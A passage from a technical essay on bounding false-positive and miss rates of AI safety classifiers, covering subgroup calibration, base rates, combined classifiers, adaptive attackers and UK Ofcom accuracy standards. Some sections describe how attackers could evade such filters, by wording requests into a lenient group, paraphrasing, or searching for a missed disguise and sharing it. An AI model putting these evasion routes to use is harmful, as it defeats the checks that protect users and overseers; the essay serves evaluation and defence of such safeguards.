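Covering a small group can require a very large random sample. If a group sends 0.5% of harmless traffic, a random sample would need about 119,000 harmless messages to contain 597 from that group. If the operator can identify the group's messages, it can sample at random within the group instead. With fewer than 99 calibration messages from a group, the system can't guarantee a 1% false-positive rate for that group, even on average, unless it passes everything the group sends.

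A guarantee for a group doesn't extend to its subgroups, such as the biologists among Fable 5's users. An operator who calibrates separately by language and by subject therefore has no guarantee for chemistry questions in Portuguese. Covering all 400 combinations of 20 languages and 20 subjects, with the same total failure probability, takes 895 messages per combination, or 358,000 in total.

The system also has to identify the group before it can choose the threshold. If it uses a second classifier to identify biology questions, the guarantee covers the messages it labels as biology. An attacker may try to word a request so that it falls into the group with the most lenient threshold. Identity checks help prevent this. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals models with more permissive biology safeguards, and an attacker would have to pass verification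 as well as get past the classifier.

Equal rates may not be the right aim. Vovk suggests setting different targets where errors do different amounts of harm. An operator might reasonably accept a false-positive rate of 5% for virology and 0.1% for cooking, and calibrating each topic separately allows both. Affected users can then at least see which rate applies to them.

### When almost every message is harmless

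Another problem is that when harmful messages are rare, most of the flags people have to act on can be false, even if the false-positive rate is low. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier detects 95% of harmful messages. In a million messages, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 95 in 10,094, or about 0.9%. With a rate of 0.05%, there are about 500 false positives, and the precision is 95 in 595, or about 16%.

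With prevalence π and detection rate D, the general formula is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Half the flags are correct when there are as many true positives as false positives, which in this example requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%. Improving the detection rate barely helps, since catching all 100 harmful messages would raise precision at a 1% false-positive rate only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

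The prevalence matters much more, and the operator usually knows it only roughly:

| Harmful messages | Precision at an FPR of 1% | Precision at an FPR of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.9% |

Calibration on harmless messages therefore cannot guarantee a precision. Results from tests with many harmful examples can also mislead. The email filter's rate of 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails was calculated by assuming that 2% of emails were harmful, which gives a precision of about 77%. If only one email in 10,000 were harmful, the same filter's precision would be below 2%.

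*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this calculation for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only two records in 100,000 are suspicious. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate must be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed intrusions do.

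He also expected staff to stop responding to alarms if they had to check 100 false ones a day to find at most two real ones. He had no experiments on computer security staff, so he relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships, which seemed to show that operators stop trusting an alarm even when half its warnings are real. It seems plausible that people reviewing flagged messages would do the same, and a reviewer who dismisses flags out of habit will dismiss some of the correct ones.

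How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a message is flagged. If the system only passes the message to a more careful classifier, a precision of 1% may be acceptable. If reviewers spend two minutes on every flag, they need 336 hours per million messages at a 1% false-positive rate and about 20 hours at 0.05%. If the system automatically suspends accounts at a precision of 16%, about five of every six suspensions will be for harmless messages.

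### A thousand harmless queries

Regular users face many checks. Take a false-positive rate of 0.05% per query, roughly the limit implied by the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on production traffic, and a user who sends 1,000 harmless queries. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}=39\%.$$

Errors are probably not independent, since people tend to ask about the same things repeatedly. Whether or not they are, the expected number of false flags is 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5, and the chance of at least one can't exceed the expected number, so it is at most 50%. The chance would be 50% if the system never wrongly flagged the same user twice, and 0.05% if it wrongly flagged either all of a user's queries or none.

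That assumes an average rate of 0.05% for these users' queries, and individual users' rates can again differ widely from the average. Suppose the system wrongly flags 5% of the queries from one user in 100 and none from the others. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but an affected user who sends 1,000 queries gets about 50 false flags.

Operators sometimes try to protect users by acting only after several flags. If errors are independent, a user with 1,000 harmless queries has a 1.4% chance of three or more false flags. Without independence, the expected number of false flags, 0.5, only guarantees that this chance is at most 0.5/3, or 17%. Waiting for several flags protects people against isolated mistakes but does little for someone whose ordinary work resembles the content the classifier is meant to detect. Apple claimed that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion. That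 figure also combined errors on single photos, so it depended on how errors within one photo library are related.

A large service is certain to flag some harmless queries. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a service that receives ten million harmless queries a day wrongly flags about 5,000 of them.

### Several classifiers at once

Fable 5 diverts a request when any one of its classifiers fires. If three classifiers each have a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is at least 1%, when they all flag the same messages, and at most 3%, when they never do. With independent errors it would be 2.97%. For classifiers with rates $r_1,\dots,r_m$, the limits are

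$$\max_j r_j\;\le\;\text{combined FPR}\;\le\; r_1+\dots+r_m.$$

Classifiers for different subjects probably make mistakes on different messages, so their combined false-positive rate may be close to the sum of their individual rates. For a user who sends 1,000 harmless queries, going from one classifier to three independent ones, each with a 0.05% false-positive rate, raises the chance of at least one false flag from 39% to 78%.

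An operator can keep the combined rate at 1% by giving each of the three classifiers a target of a third of a percent. With 2,000 calibration messages, the rank rule then allows five messages above each threshold, or at most 15 in total. Calibrating the system as a whole is usually better. The operator uses separate data to put the three scores on a common scale, takes the highest score for each message, and applies the rank rule to these highest scores. This allows 19 messages above the threshold and requires no assumption about how the classifiers' errors are related.

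Under a high-confidence guarantee, the failure probabilities of separate bounds also add up. If three classifiers each have a bound with a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one bound fails can be as high as 15%. The combined score needs only one bound, but the operator has to recalibrate it after adding a fourth classifier.

### Which unit the rate counts

Suppose a session has 20 messages and a user has 50 sessions a year, all harmless, on a system that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages. The operator could report any of these rates:

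| Unit | Share wrongly flagged at least once, with independent errors | Upper limit without independence |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Session | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Account, over one year | 39% | 50% |

All three describe the same system, and a company choosing one for an announcement will naturally prefer the first. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 was a session rate, which looks worse than a rate per message would. Nobody can convert it to a rate per message without more information. If every session had 20 messages and the classifiers triggered in 5% of sessions, they could have flagged anywhere from 0.25% to 5% of messages.

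Rates per task are also hard to interpret. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 23 of 267 tasks on a test of computer work needed a fallback, but a single flag anywhere in a long task could be enough for it to count. Longer tasks give the classifiers more chances to fire, which may explain part of the 35% rate on Agents' Last Exam. Task length can't explain everything, because GDPval-AA also uses agents and had a rate of 2%.

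A bound for a small unit, such as a message, limits the rate for a larger one only to the sum of the bounds on its parts, which soon becomes too large to be useful. A guarantee of 1% per message allows a rate of 20% per session of 20 messages, and allows every account to be flagged at least once a year. For a tighter guarantee per account, the operator has to calibrate on each harmless account's highest score over a year, as with conversations. The usual minimum sample sizes for a 1% target (99 for the rank rule, 299 for the umbrella rule) are then numbers of accounts. This also handles the dependence between one user's messages, provided the accounts are independent or at least exchangeable. But the operator has to wait a year for the data, and by then the users, their questions and probably the classifier will have changed.

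## From a bounded false-positive rate to a safe system

Suppose an operator has dealt with all of these problems. The calibration messages match the traffic, reviewers labelled them correctly, and the bound covers accounts as well as messages. The operator may now want to announce that the system is safe. Written out in full, the reasoning would be:

1. The filter rarely flags harmless content.
2. It catches harmful content.
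3. Future harmful content will resemble the kind that the developers tested.
4. The harms it looks for are the ones that matter.
5. A flag leads to the right action.
6. Therefore, the system is safe.

A bound on the false-positive rate supports only the first premise. If "safe" means that harmful content rarely does damage, the conclusion does not depend on that premise, since a filter that blocked everything would be safe in that sense, though useless.

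The other four premises multiply. Let c be the share of harmful messages that fall into the categories the classifier covers, D its detection rate on those messages in deployment, and a the share of correct flags that lead to effective action. If the classifier catches nothing outside its categories, then

$$\text{share of harmful messages stopped}=c\times D\times a.$$

As an invented example, suppose the categories cover 80% of harmful messages, and 90% of the covered messages resemble the test examples. The classifier catches 95% of those and half of the other covered messages, so D is 90.5%. If 90% of correct flags lead to effective action, the system stops 65% of harmful messages. About a third still get through, even though each figure looks respectable by itself and the false-positive rate is not part of the calculation.

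### Why the bound leaves detection open

All the false-positive bounds in the earlier sections are calculations on the scores of harmless messages. Write T for the threshold and C for the certificate, meaning the stated bound and its confidence level. Both depend only on the calibration scores:

$$(T,C)=g(S_1,\dots,S_n).$$

The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that score above T, and harmful messages do not appear on the right-hand side. The detection rate can therefore take any value d while T and C stay the same. If a share d of harmful traffic consists of copies of one message that scores above T, and the rest consists of copies of one that does not, the detection rate is exactly d. So a certificate of 1% is compatible with a detection rate of 0%, 50% or 100%.

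Real harmful traffic contains more than two messages, and developers usually know something about what it looks like. But that knowledge comes from harmful examples, which the certificate does not use.

An operator can get the lowest possible upper bound on the false-positive rate for a given sample size by switching the filter off. The filter then flags none of the 2,000 harmless test messages, so the exact 95% upper bound is 0.15%.

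Raising a given classifier's threshold lowers its detection rate along with its FPR, which counts against inferring safety from a low FPR. If all we learn about a classifier is that its operator has raised the threshold, we should expect it to miss more.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) make the same point about detectors built from safe examples alone. They used only safe examples to avoid relying on known attacks, because new ones keep appearing. Their detectors convert a language model's internal activations at the end of its answer into thousands of features, of which only about a hundred are typically active at once. The detectors then group the safe examples into clusters. In the simpler of their two versions, an answer's score is its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, so unusual answers get high scores.

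Chen and colleagues prove that an operator can bound such a detector's FPR using further safe examples and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. They note that controlling false positives does not by itself bound the share of unsafe inputs the detector misses. That share depends on the distribution of unsafe inputs, which the operator cannot learn from the safe examples.

Their experiments show how far detection can vary at a single FPR. They compared several detectors on the activations of Ministral 8B, a language model, at the threshold where each one flagged 5% of safe inputs. The detection rates below are averages over harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks:

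| Detector | Detection rate at an FPR of 5% |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier trained on safe and unsafe examples | 96.4% |
| One-Class SVM | 69.4% |
| Chen and colleagues' learned version | 68.5% |
| Chen and colleagues' simpler version | 67.5% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 66.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 45.8% |
| CVDD | 35.8% |
| Deep SVDD | 2.2% |

All but the first learned only from safe examples. Deep SVDD flagged unsafe inputs less often than safe ones, so flagging 5% of inputs at random would have worked better. Detection also varied with the language model. The simpler version caught 67.5% of unsafe inputs on Ministral 8B but 26.4% on Gemma 4 26B.

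These detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is, not how harmful it is. When Chen and colleagues added harmless inputs from two new domains to the tests, the simpler detector often scored them as more suspicious than the unsafe ones. On the worst of the six models, a random unsafe input scored higher than a random harmless one only 27% of the time. Adjusting the scores within each cluster raised this to at least 96% on every model, but the adjustment relied partly on harmful examples, since it required labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data.

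### Filters calibrated on unsafe actions

A bound on misses likewise does not bound false positives. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calibrated filters on unsafe examples to limit misses. In their simulation, a planning program steers a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. A filter checks each proposed action and brakes the ball if the action looks likely to end in a collision.

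They compared three filters. The first used the planner's internal representation of the camera image, the second used a version of that representation trained partly on safety labels, and the third used a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold by rank on 598 unsafe actions, so that the probability of accepting a new unsafe action, averaged over calibration sets, was at most 2%.

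| Filter | Unsafe actions accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's representation | 1.8% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Jointly trained representation | 2.1% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters have the same guarantee and, within sampling error, the same miss rate. But one refuses about half as many safe actions as the others, and with it the planner reaches as many goals as it does without a filter. A filter that refused every action would also satisfy the guarantee, but the ball would never reach a goal. Calibrating on unsafe actions gives no information about needless refusals, so Mootz and colleagues had to measure those separately on safe actions.

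The 2% is also an average over kinds of danger. Of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block, the first filter accepted 15.3% and the third accepted 2.9%. The first filter's representation had lost the block's position, but its overall miss rate was still on target because most unsafe actions involved walls.

### Bounding both error rates

An operator can also bound the miss rate. This requires a second calibration set of harmful messages, and the operator must split the failure probability between the two bounds.

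The threshold must be high enough to meet the false-positive limit and low enough to meet the miss limit. Suppose the operator has the usual 2,000 harmless messages and 200 harmful ones. The limits are 1% for the false-positive rate and 10% for the miss rate, and the total failure probability of 5% is split equally between the two limits.

1. With δ = 2.5%, the umbrella rule allows 11 of the 2,000 harmless messages above the threshold. The threshold must therefore be at least L, the 12th-highest harmless score.
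2. The same calculation for the harmful messages allows 11 of the 200 to score at or below the threshold. (That both numbers are 11 is a coincidence.) The threshold must therefore be strictly below U, the 12th-lowest harmful score.
3. Each limit fails with a probability of at most 2.5%, so both hold with a probability of at least 95%, however the two sets depend on each other.

In general, with limits α and β and failure probabilities δ₀ and δ₁,

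$$P\big(\mathrm{FPR}(t)\le\alpha\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{miss}(t)\le\beta\ \text{ for every } t \text{ with } L\le t<U\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta_0-\delta_1.$$

The statement covers every threshold in the interval, so the operator can choose one after looking at the data. If L is at or above U, the interval is empty and the operator cannot certify any threshold. *Learn then Test*, which can handle several limits at once, would also return no threshold.

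A small sample of harmful messages makes the second limit hard to meet. For a miss rate of at most 10% with δ₁ = 2.5%:

| Harmful calibration messages | Most that may score at or below the threshold | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 11 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 81 | 8.1% |

A limit of 1% on the miss rate would require at least 368 harmful messages, all of them above the threshold.

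The split can be unequal. Giving 0.5% to the harmless side and 4.5% to the harmful side would allow 9 harmless messages above the threshold and 12 harmful ones at or below it. This may suit an operator who can easily collect more harmless messages.

The attempt can fail, as it does with Claude's email scores. The threshold with an FPR of 0.8% was too low for the umbrella rule, and the next stricter one misses 27.1% of the phishing and spam, or about 54 in 200. To miss no more than 11 in 200, the operator would have to use a threshold that flags 6% of legitimate email.

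More data would not help here. Even if the operator knew the true rates exactly, the lowest threshold with an FPR below 1% would miss 12.5% of the harmful emails, which is over the limit. The operator would have to accept a higher miss rate or find a better classifier. BERT, which caught 99.5% of the phishing and spam at an FPR of 0.6%, would probably give the operator a wide choice of thresholds.

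Sometimes no classifier can meet the limits on both the miss rate and the FPR, because the messages don't contain enough information. Suppose 20% of harmful messages are dual-use questions that harmless users also ask, in the same words and with the same relative frequencies, and these questions make up 4% of harmless traffic. A filter that passes them all has a miss rate of at least 20%. To get down to 10%, it has to flag at least half of them, including half of those from harmless users, so the FPR is at least 2%. An operator who wants a 10% miss rate and a 1% FPR needs information beyond the text, such as verified information about who is asking.

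Mootz and colleagues measure this kind of conflict in their maze. They group similar situations and actions into cells and define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. To refuse every recorded unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse all the safe actions in the same cells, so the share of safe actions it refuses is at least the overlap. The overlap was 96% to 97% for the planner's representation and 44% to 46% for the separate safety encoder. The filters they deployed refused a smaller share of safe actions because they could distinguish actions within a cell. They also accepted about 2% of unsafe actions, whereas the overlap is the minimum for a filter that accepts none.

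### The cost in detection, and recovering some of it

A strict limit on false positives can sharply reduce detection, even without a limit on misses. GPT-4o's detection of phishing and spam, for example, fell from 88.7% to 56.4% under the rank rule. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, found a similar loss of detection in programs that detect machine-written text, where a false positive means accusing someone of using a language model to write something they wrote themselves.

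One study used existing detectors that score a text by how predictable it is to a language model, and set their thresholds by ranking their scores on 5,000 human-written texts. On MAGE, a public dataset, a detector called Binoculars caught 50.2% of machine-written texts at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but 24.1% at a target of 0.5%.

Part of the loss came from using one threshold for texts of every length. Longer texts tended to get higher scores, so long human texts raised the threshold and short machine-written ones went undetected. Zhu and colleagues sorted the calibration texts into intervals of length and set a separate threshold for each interval. This method, which they call multiscaled conformal prediction, applies the rank rule within each interval, so the average guarantee still holds.

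| Detector and dataset | Target 1%, one threshold | Target 1%, by length | Target 0.5%, one threshold | Target 0.5%, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, MAGE | 50.2% | 75.8% | 24.1% | 73.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, MAGE | 59.8% | 65.9% | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| Binoculars, RealDet | 80.8% | 86.3% | 73.6% | 84.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, RealDet | 64.5% | 73.2% | 51.7% | 69.3% |

The figures are detection rates. RealDet is the researchers' own dataset, with texts from 22 language models. (For Fast-DetectGPT on MAGE, the paper's main results give the multiscaled method 67.9% and 61.2%, higher than in this comparison.)

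Separate thresholds tripled detection in one case but raised it by barely 3 percentage points in another, so an operator can't assume that grouping will restore the lost detection. Grouping works when a known feature such as length shifts the scores of harmless texts and allows a lower threshold for other groups. It also divides the calibration set, which limits the number of groups. At a target false-positive rate of 0.5%, an interval with fewer than 199 human texts can never produce a flag, so 5,000 texts can support at most 25 intervals.

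Zhu and colleagues also attacked the detectors by paraphrasing the machine-written texts or by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing up to 3% of their tokens. The attacks changed only the machine-written texts, so they did not affect the thresholds or the false-positive bound for human authors. They did reduce detection, which the bound does not measure, although the multiscaled version held up better than the original detectors.

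### People who adapt to the filter

A bound on the miss rate assumes that future harmful messages are drawn from the same distribution as the harmful calibration messages. People trying to get something past a filter can break this assumption by changing what they send until something works. Their later attempts then depend on the filter's earlier decisions, so they are not exchangeable with a sample the operator collected beforehand. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that unsafe inputs may evolve as attackers find new strategies.

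A filter might detect 999 of 1,000 ways of disguising a harmful request. If testers pick a way at random for each attempt, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and there is a 74% chance that 300 attempts all fail. If all 300 fail, the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%, which is correct for attempts picked at random. Someone who tries the ways without repeating any finds the one the filter misses after about 500 attempts on average, and can then use it every time. If they tell others, the miss rate on real attempts could approach 100%, even though the filter has not changed.

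The same problem affects tests in which people deliberately try to break a system. The rule of three requires every attempt to have the same chance of success, independently of the others, so 1,000 failed attempts do not establish a miss rate of at most 0.3%. Good testers learn from each failure, so the chance changes as they go. They may also try many small variations on one idea, and a thousand of those may provide little more information than a single attempt. Most importantly, the attempts are not a random sample of what future attackers will do.

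If skilled people search for a month and find no way past a filter, it probably has no weakness that people with those skills can easily find in a month. In some ways, this is more reassuring than a bound from random attempts, because the testers were looking for weaknesses. But there is no formula for calculating a miss rate from the 3,000 hours that volunteers spent attacking Anthropic's prototype.

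An operator could get a binomial count by treating each team of testers as one trial. If 20 independent teams each spend a month trying to break the filter and none succeeds, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance that a team breaks it is 13.9%. That bound is much weaker than 0.3%, and it covers only teams drawn at random from the same population, with the same time and tools. Real attackers select themselves, may take a year, and can build on each other's work.

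Repeated attempts are a problem even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If the miss rate is 1% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

The maze experiment shows that a miss-rate bound can stop applying even when nobody is trying to defeat the filter. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, whereas the planner chooses actions that lead towards its goal. Among the filters with nearly equal miss rates on random actions, the share of the planner's runs that ended in a wall collision ranged from 0% to 6%. The filter with the separate safety encoder had the highest collision rate, perhaps partly because it let the ball move more. Mootz and colleagues leave a bound for planned actions to future work.

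The adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès holds for any sequence, including one that an adversary chooses. But applying it to misses would require lowering the threshold after each harmful message that got through, and the operator often never learns about those. Even with perfect information, the rule would control only the long-run average, which offers little protection if a single miss is enough to cause serious harm.

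### Which harms count, and what happens after a flag

A miss rate gives every harmful message the same weight. Suppose 990 of 1,000 harmful messages are insults and 10 contain instructions for a weapon. A classifier that catches all the insults and none of the instructions has a miss rate of 1%. An operator who cares more about the instructions has to bound their miss rate separately, but with only 10 examples, the lowest possible upper bound at 95% confidence is 26%, and that requires the classifier to catch all 10.

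Some harm also falls outside the classifier's categories. The classifiers behind the 0.38% increase in refusals in *Constitutional Classifiers* looked for chemical-weapons content, and their test results don't apply to fraud or harassment. A person could also spread a harmful project over many individually harmless messages, and a classifier that scores single messages would correctly pass all of them.

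The premise about action is the only premise through which a low false-positive rate can help stop harmful content. In the earlier example of a million messages with 100 harmful ones, a classifier with a detection rate of 95% and an FPR of 1% produced 336 hours of review work. If reviewers have only 100 hours and take the flags in random order, they reach about 30% of the flags, and so about 28 of the 100 harmful messages. With an FPR of 0.05%, reviewing all the flags takes 20 hours, so they reach all 95 harmful messages that the classifier flagged.

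That comparison assumes a better classifier. If the operator lowers the FPR only by raising the threshold, the detection rate also falls. The number of harmful messages stopped could then rise or fall, so the operator has to measure it.

Reviewing a flag does not ensure that the right action follows. A reviewer may dismiss a correct flag, or confirm it after the damage is done. Suspending an account does little if its owner can open another within minutes. Calibration scores don't measure these failures, which depend on the organisation around the classifier.

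### The UK's minimum standards of accuracy

The United Kingdom is trying to judge detection technology by more than a single error rate. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can send a platform or search engine a *Technology Notice*, which can require it to use accredited technology against terrorism or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. For CSEA content, the requirement can cover private communications. Accredited technology has to meet standards that the government approves on Ofcom's advice. The government published these standards on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*.

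Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), published in May, contains the draft that went to the government for approval. It has 16 objectives under four principles. Technical performance, fairness and robustness each count for 30% of the overall score, and maintainability counts for 10%.

Developers answer questions about each objective and supply evidence. An assessor gives 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and none if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. The points for an objective, as a percentage of the maximum, have to reach 80 for performance metrics and 40 for every other objective. Each principle also needs 60, and so does the overall score. (The last requirement has no effect, because a weighted average of four scores of at least 60 is always at least 60.)

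The draft defines the false-positive rate in the usual way, unlike the EU's reporting form. It requires developers to evaluate this rate along with other suitable measures, but it sets no maximum for the rate, no minimum detection rate, and no sample size or confidence level.

Its requirements match the premises of the safety argument as follows:

| Premise | What Ofcom's draft requires |
|---|---|
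| The filter rarely flags harmless content | An evaluation of the FPR, with no numerical limit |
| It catches harmful content | Results showing that it can detect such content, with no minimum rate |
| Future harmful content resembles the tested kind | Representative data, monitoring for decline over time, and defences against adversarial attacks |
| The harms it looks for are the ones that matter | Nothing, since the Act limits the standards to terrorism and CSEA content |
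| A flag leads to the right action | Very little beyond audits of automated decisions |

This covers much more of the argument than a certificate does, though less precisely. The grades measure the quality of the evidence, and only indirectly the accuracy of the technology. A developer who thoroughly documents an FPR of 2% and argues convincingly that it suits the intended use could score higher than one with poor documentation and an FPR of 0.01%. The pass mark of 40 for most objectives is also lenient. If the objective on adversarial attacks had five questions, a developer could pass it with full marks on two and zero on the other three, as long as the rest of the robustness score was high enough.

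According to the draft, accreditation means only that Ofcom could consider requiring the technology. It is not an endorsement, and Ofcom does not claim that it proves a system safe. Ofcom must decide separately whether a notice would be necessary and proportionate, and it could not issue any notices until the standards existed. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, records more than 800 responses to the consultation on the standards, 782 of them linked to a campaign by the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation.

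Ofcom chose an audit of developers' evidence and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this. A test on one dataset is weak evidence of how a technology will perform on a different service, and it cannot show whether the developer will maintain the product. Independent testers would also need lawful access to abuse material. Ofcom's December 2024 consultation described the evaluation of such technologies as an evolving field, so a fixed test could quickly become outdated.

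The main objection is that developers choose which results to submit. They could pick the threshold, the dataset or the best of 20 versions after seeing the results, and each can invalidate a bound. An assessor who sees only the documents may not notice.

The case against independent testing is also much weaker for false positives than for detection. Harmless images are legal and plentiful, and a tester could keep them secret from developers. If a classifier flagged none of about three million independently sampled harmless images, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that its FPR is at most one in a million. A regulator could therefore require an independent test of the FPR and rely on an audit for the rest.

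### Uses of a bound on false positives

A certificate on the false-positive rate matters most to people who might be wrongly flagged, especially when the consequences are severe. In November 2026, Ofcom announced duties, separate from the minimum standards, that would require online services to ban users who create, upload or share child sexual abuse material. Cyprus Mail's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* (2026) reports that some services would also have to use automated tools to find previously unknown material. Ofcom expects the duties to take effect from early 2027, if Parliament approves them.

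Judging new images leaves more room for mistakes than matching known images against a database. For example, a classifier might wrongly flag a parent's photograph of a child in the bath. If a service checks ten million harmless images a day, a guaranteed FPR of at most 0.001% limits the expected number of wrong flags to 100 a day. A human check before any ban could further reduce the number of wrongly banned users. Users benefit from this limit even if they don't know the detection rate.

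The bound also helps an operator plan how many reviewers to hire. If the FPR is at most 1% and the operator is confident that no more than one message in 1,000 is harmful, a million messages should produce at most about 11,000 flags on average, even if the classifier catches every harmful one. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 366 hours. The operator doesn't need to know the detection rate to make this estimate, but should allow for busy days and sudden waves of harmful messages.

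Developers can also compare two classifiers fairly by setting both to the same FPR on the same harmless messages and measuring which one catches more harmful messages. At their default thresholds, one may catch more only because its threshold is lower.

Detectors that perform similarly on an overall measure can also differ at a fixed FPR. On the language model Qwen3 8B, Chen and colleagues' two detectors were almost equally likely to score a random unsafe input above a random safe one (91.5% and 91.7%). But at an FPR of 5%, the simpler version caught 42.9% of unsafe inputs and the learned version caught 58.1%. The order may change at lower rates, so developers should compare detectors at the FPR they intend to use. For a target of 0.05%, 2,000 harmless messages are too few for this comparison, because the threshold would depend on a single message.
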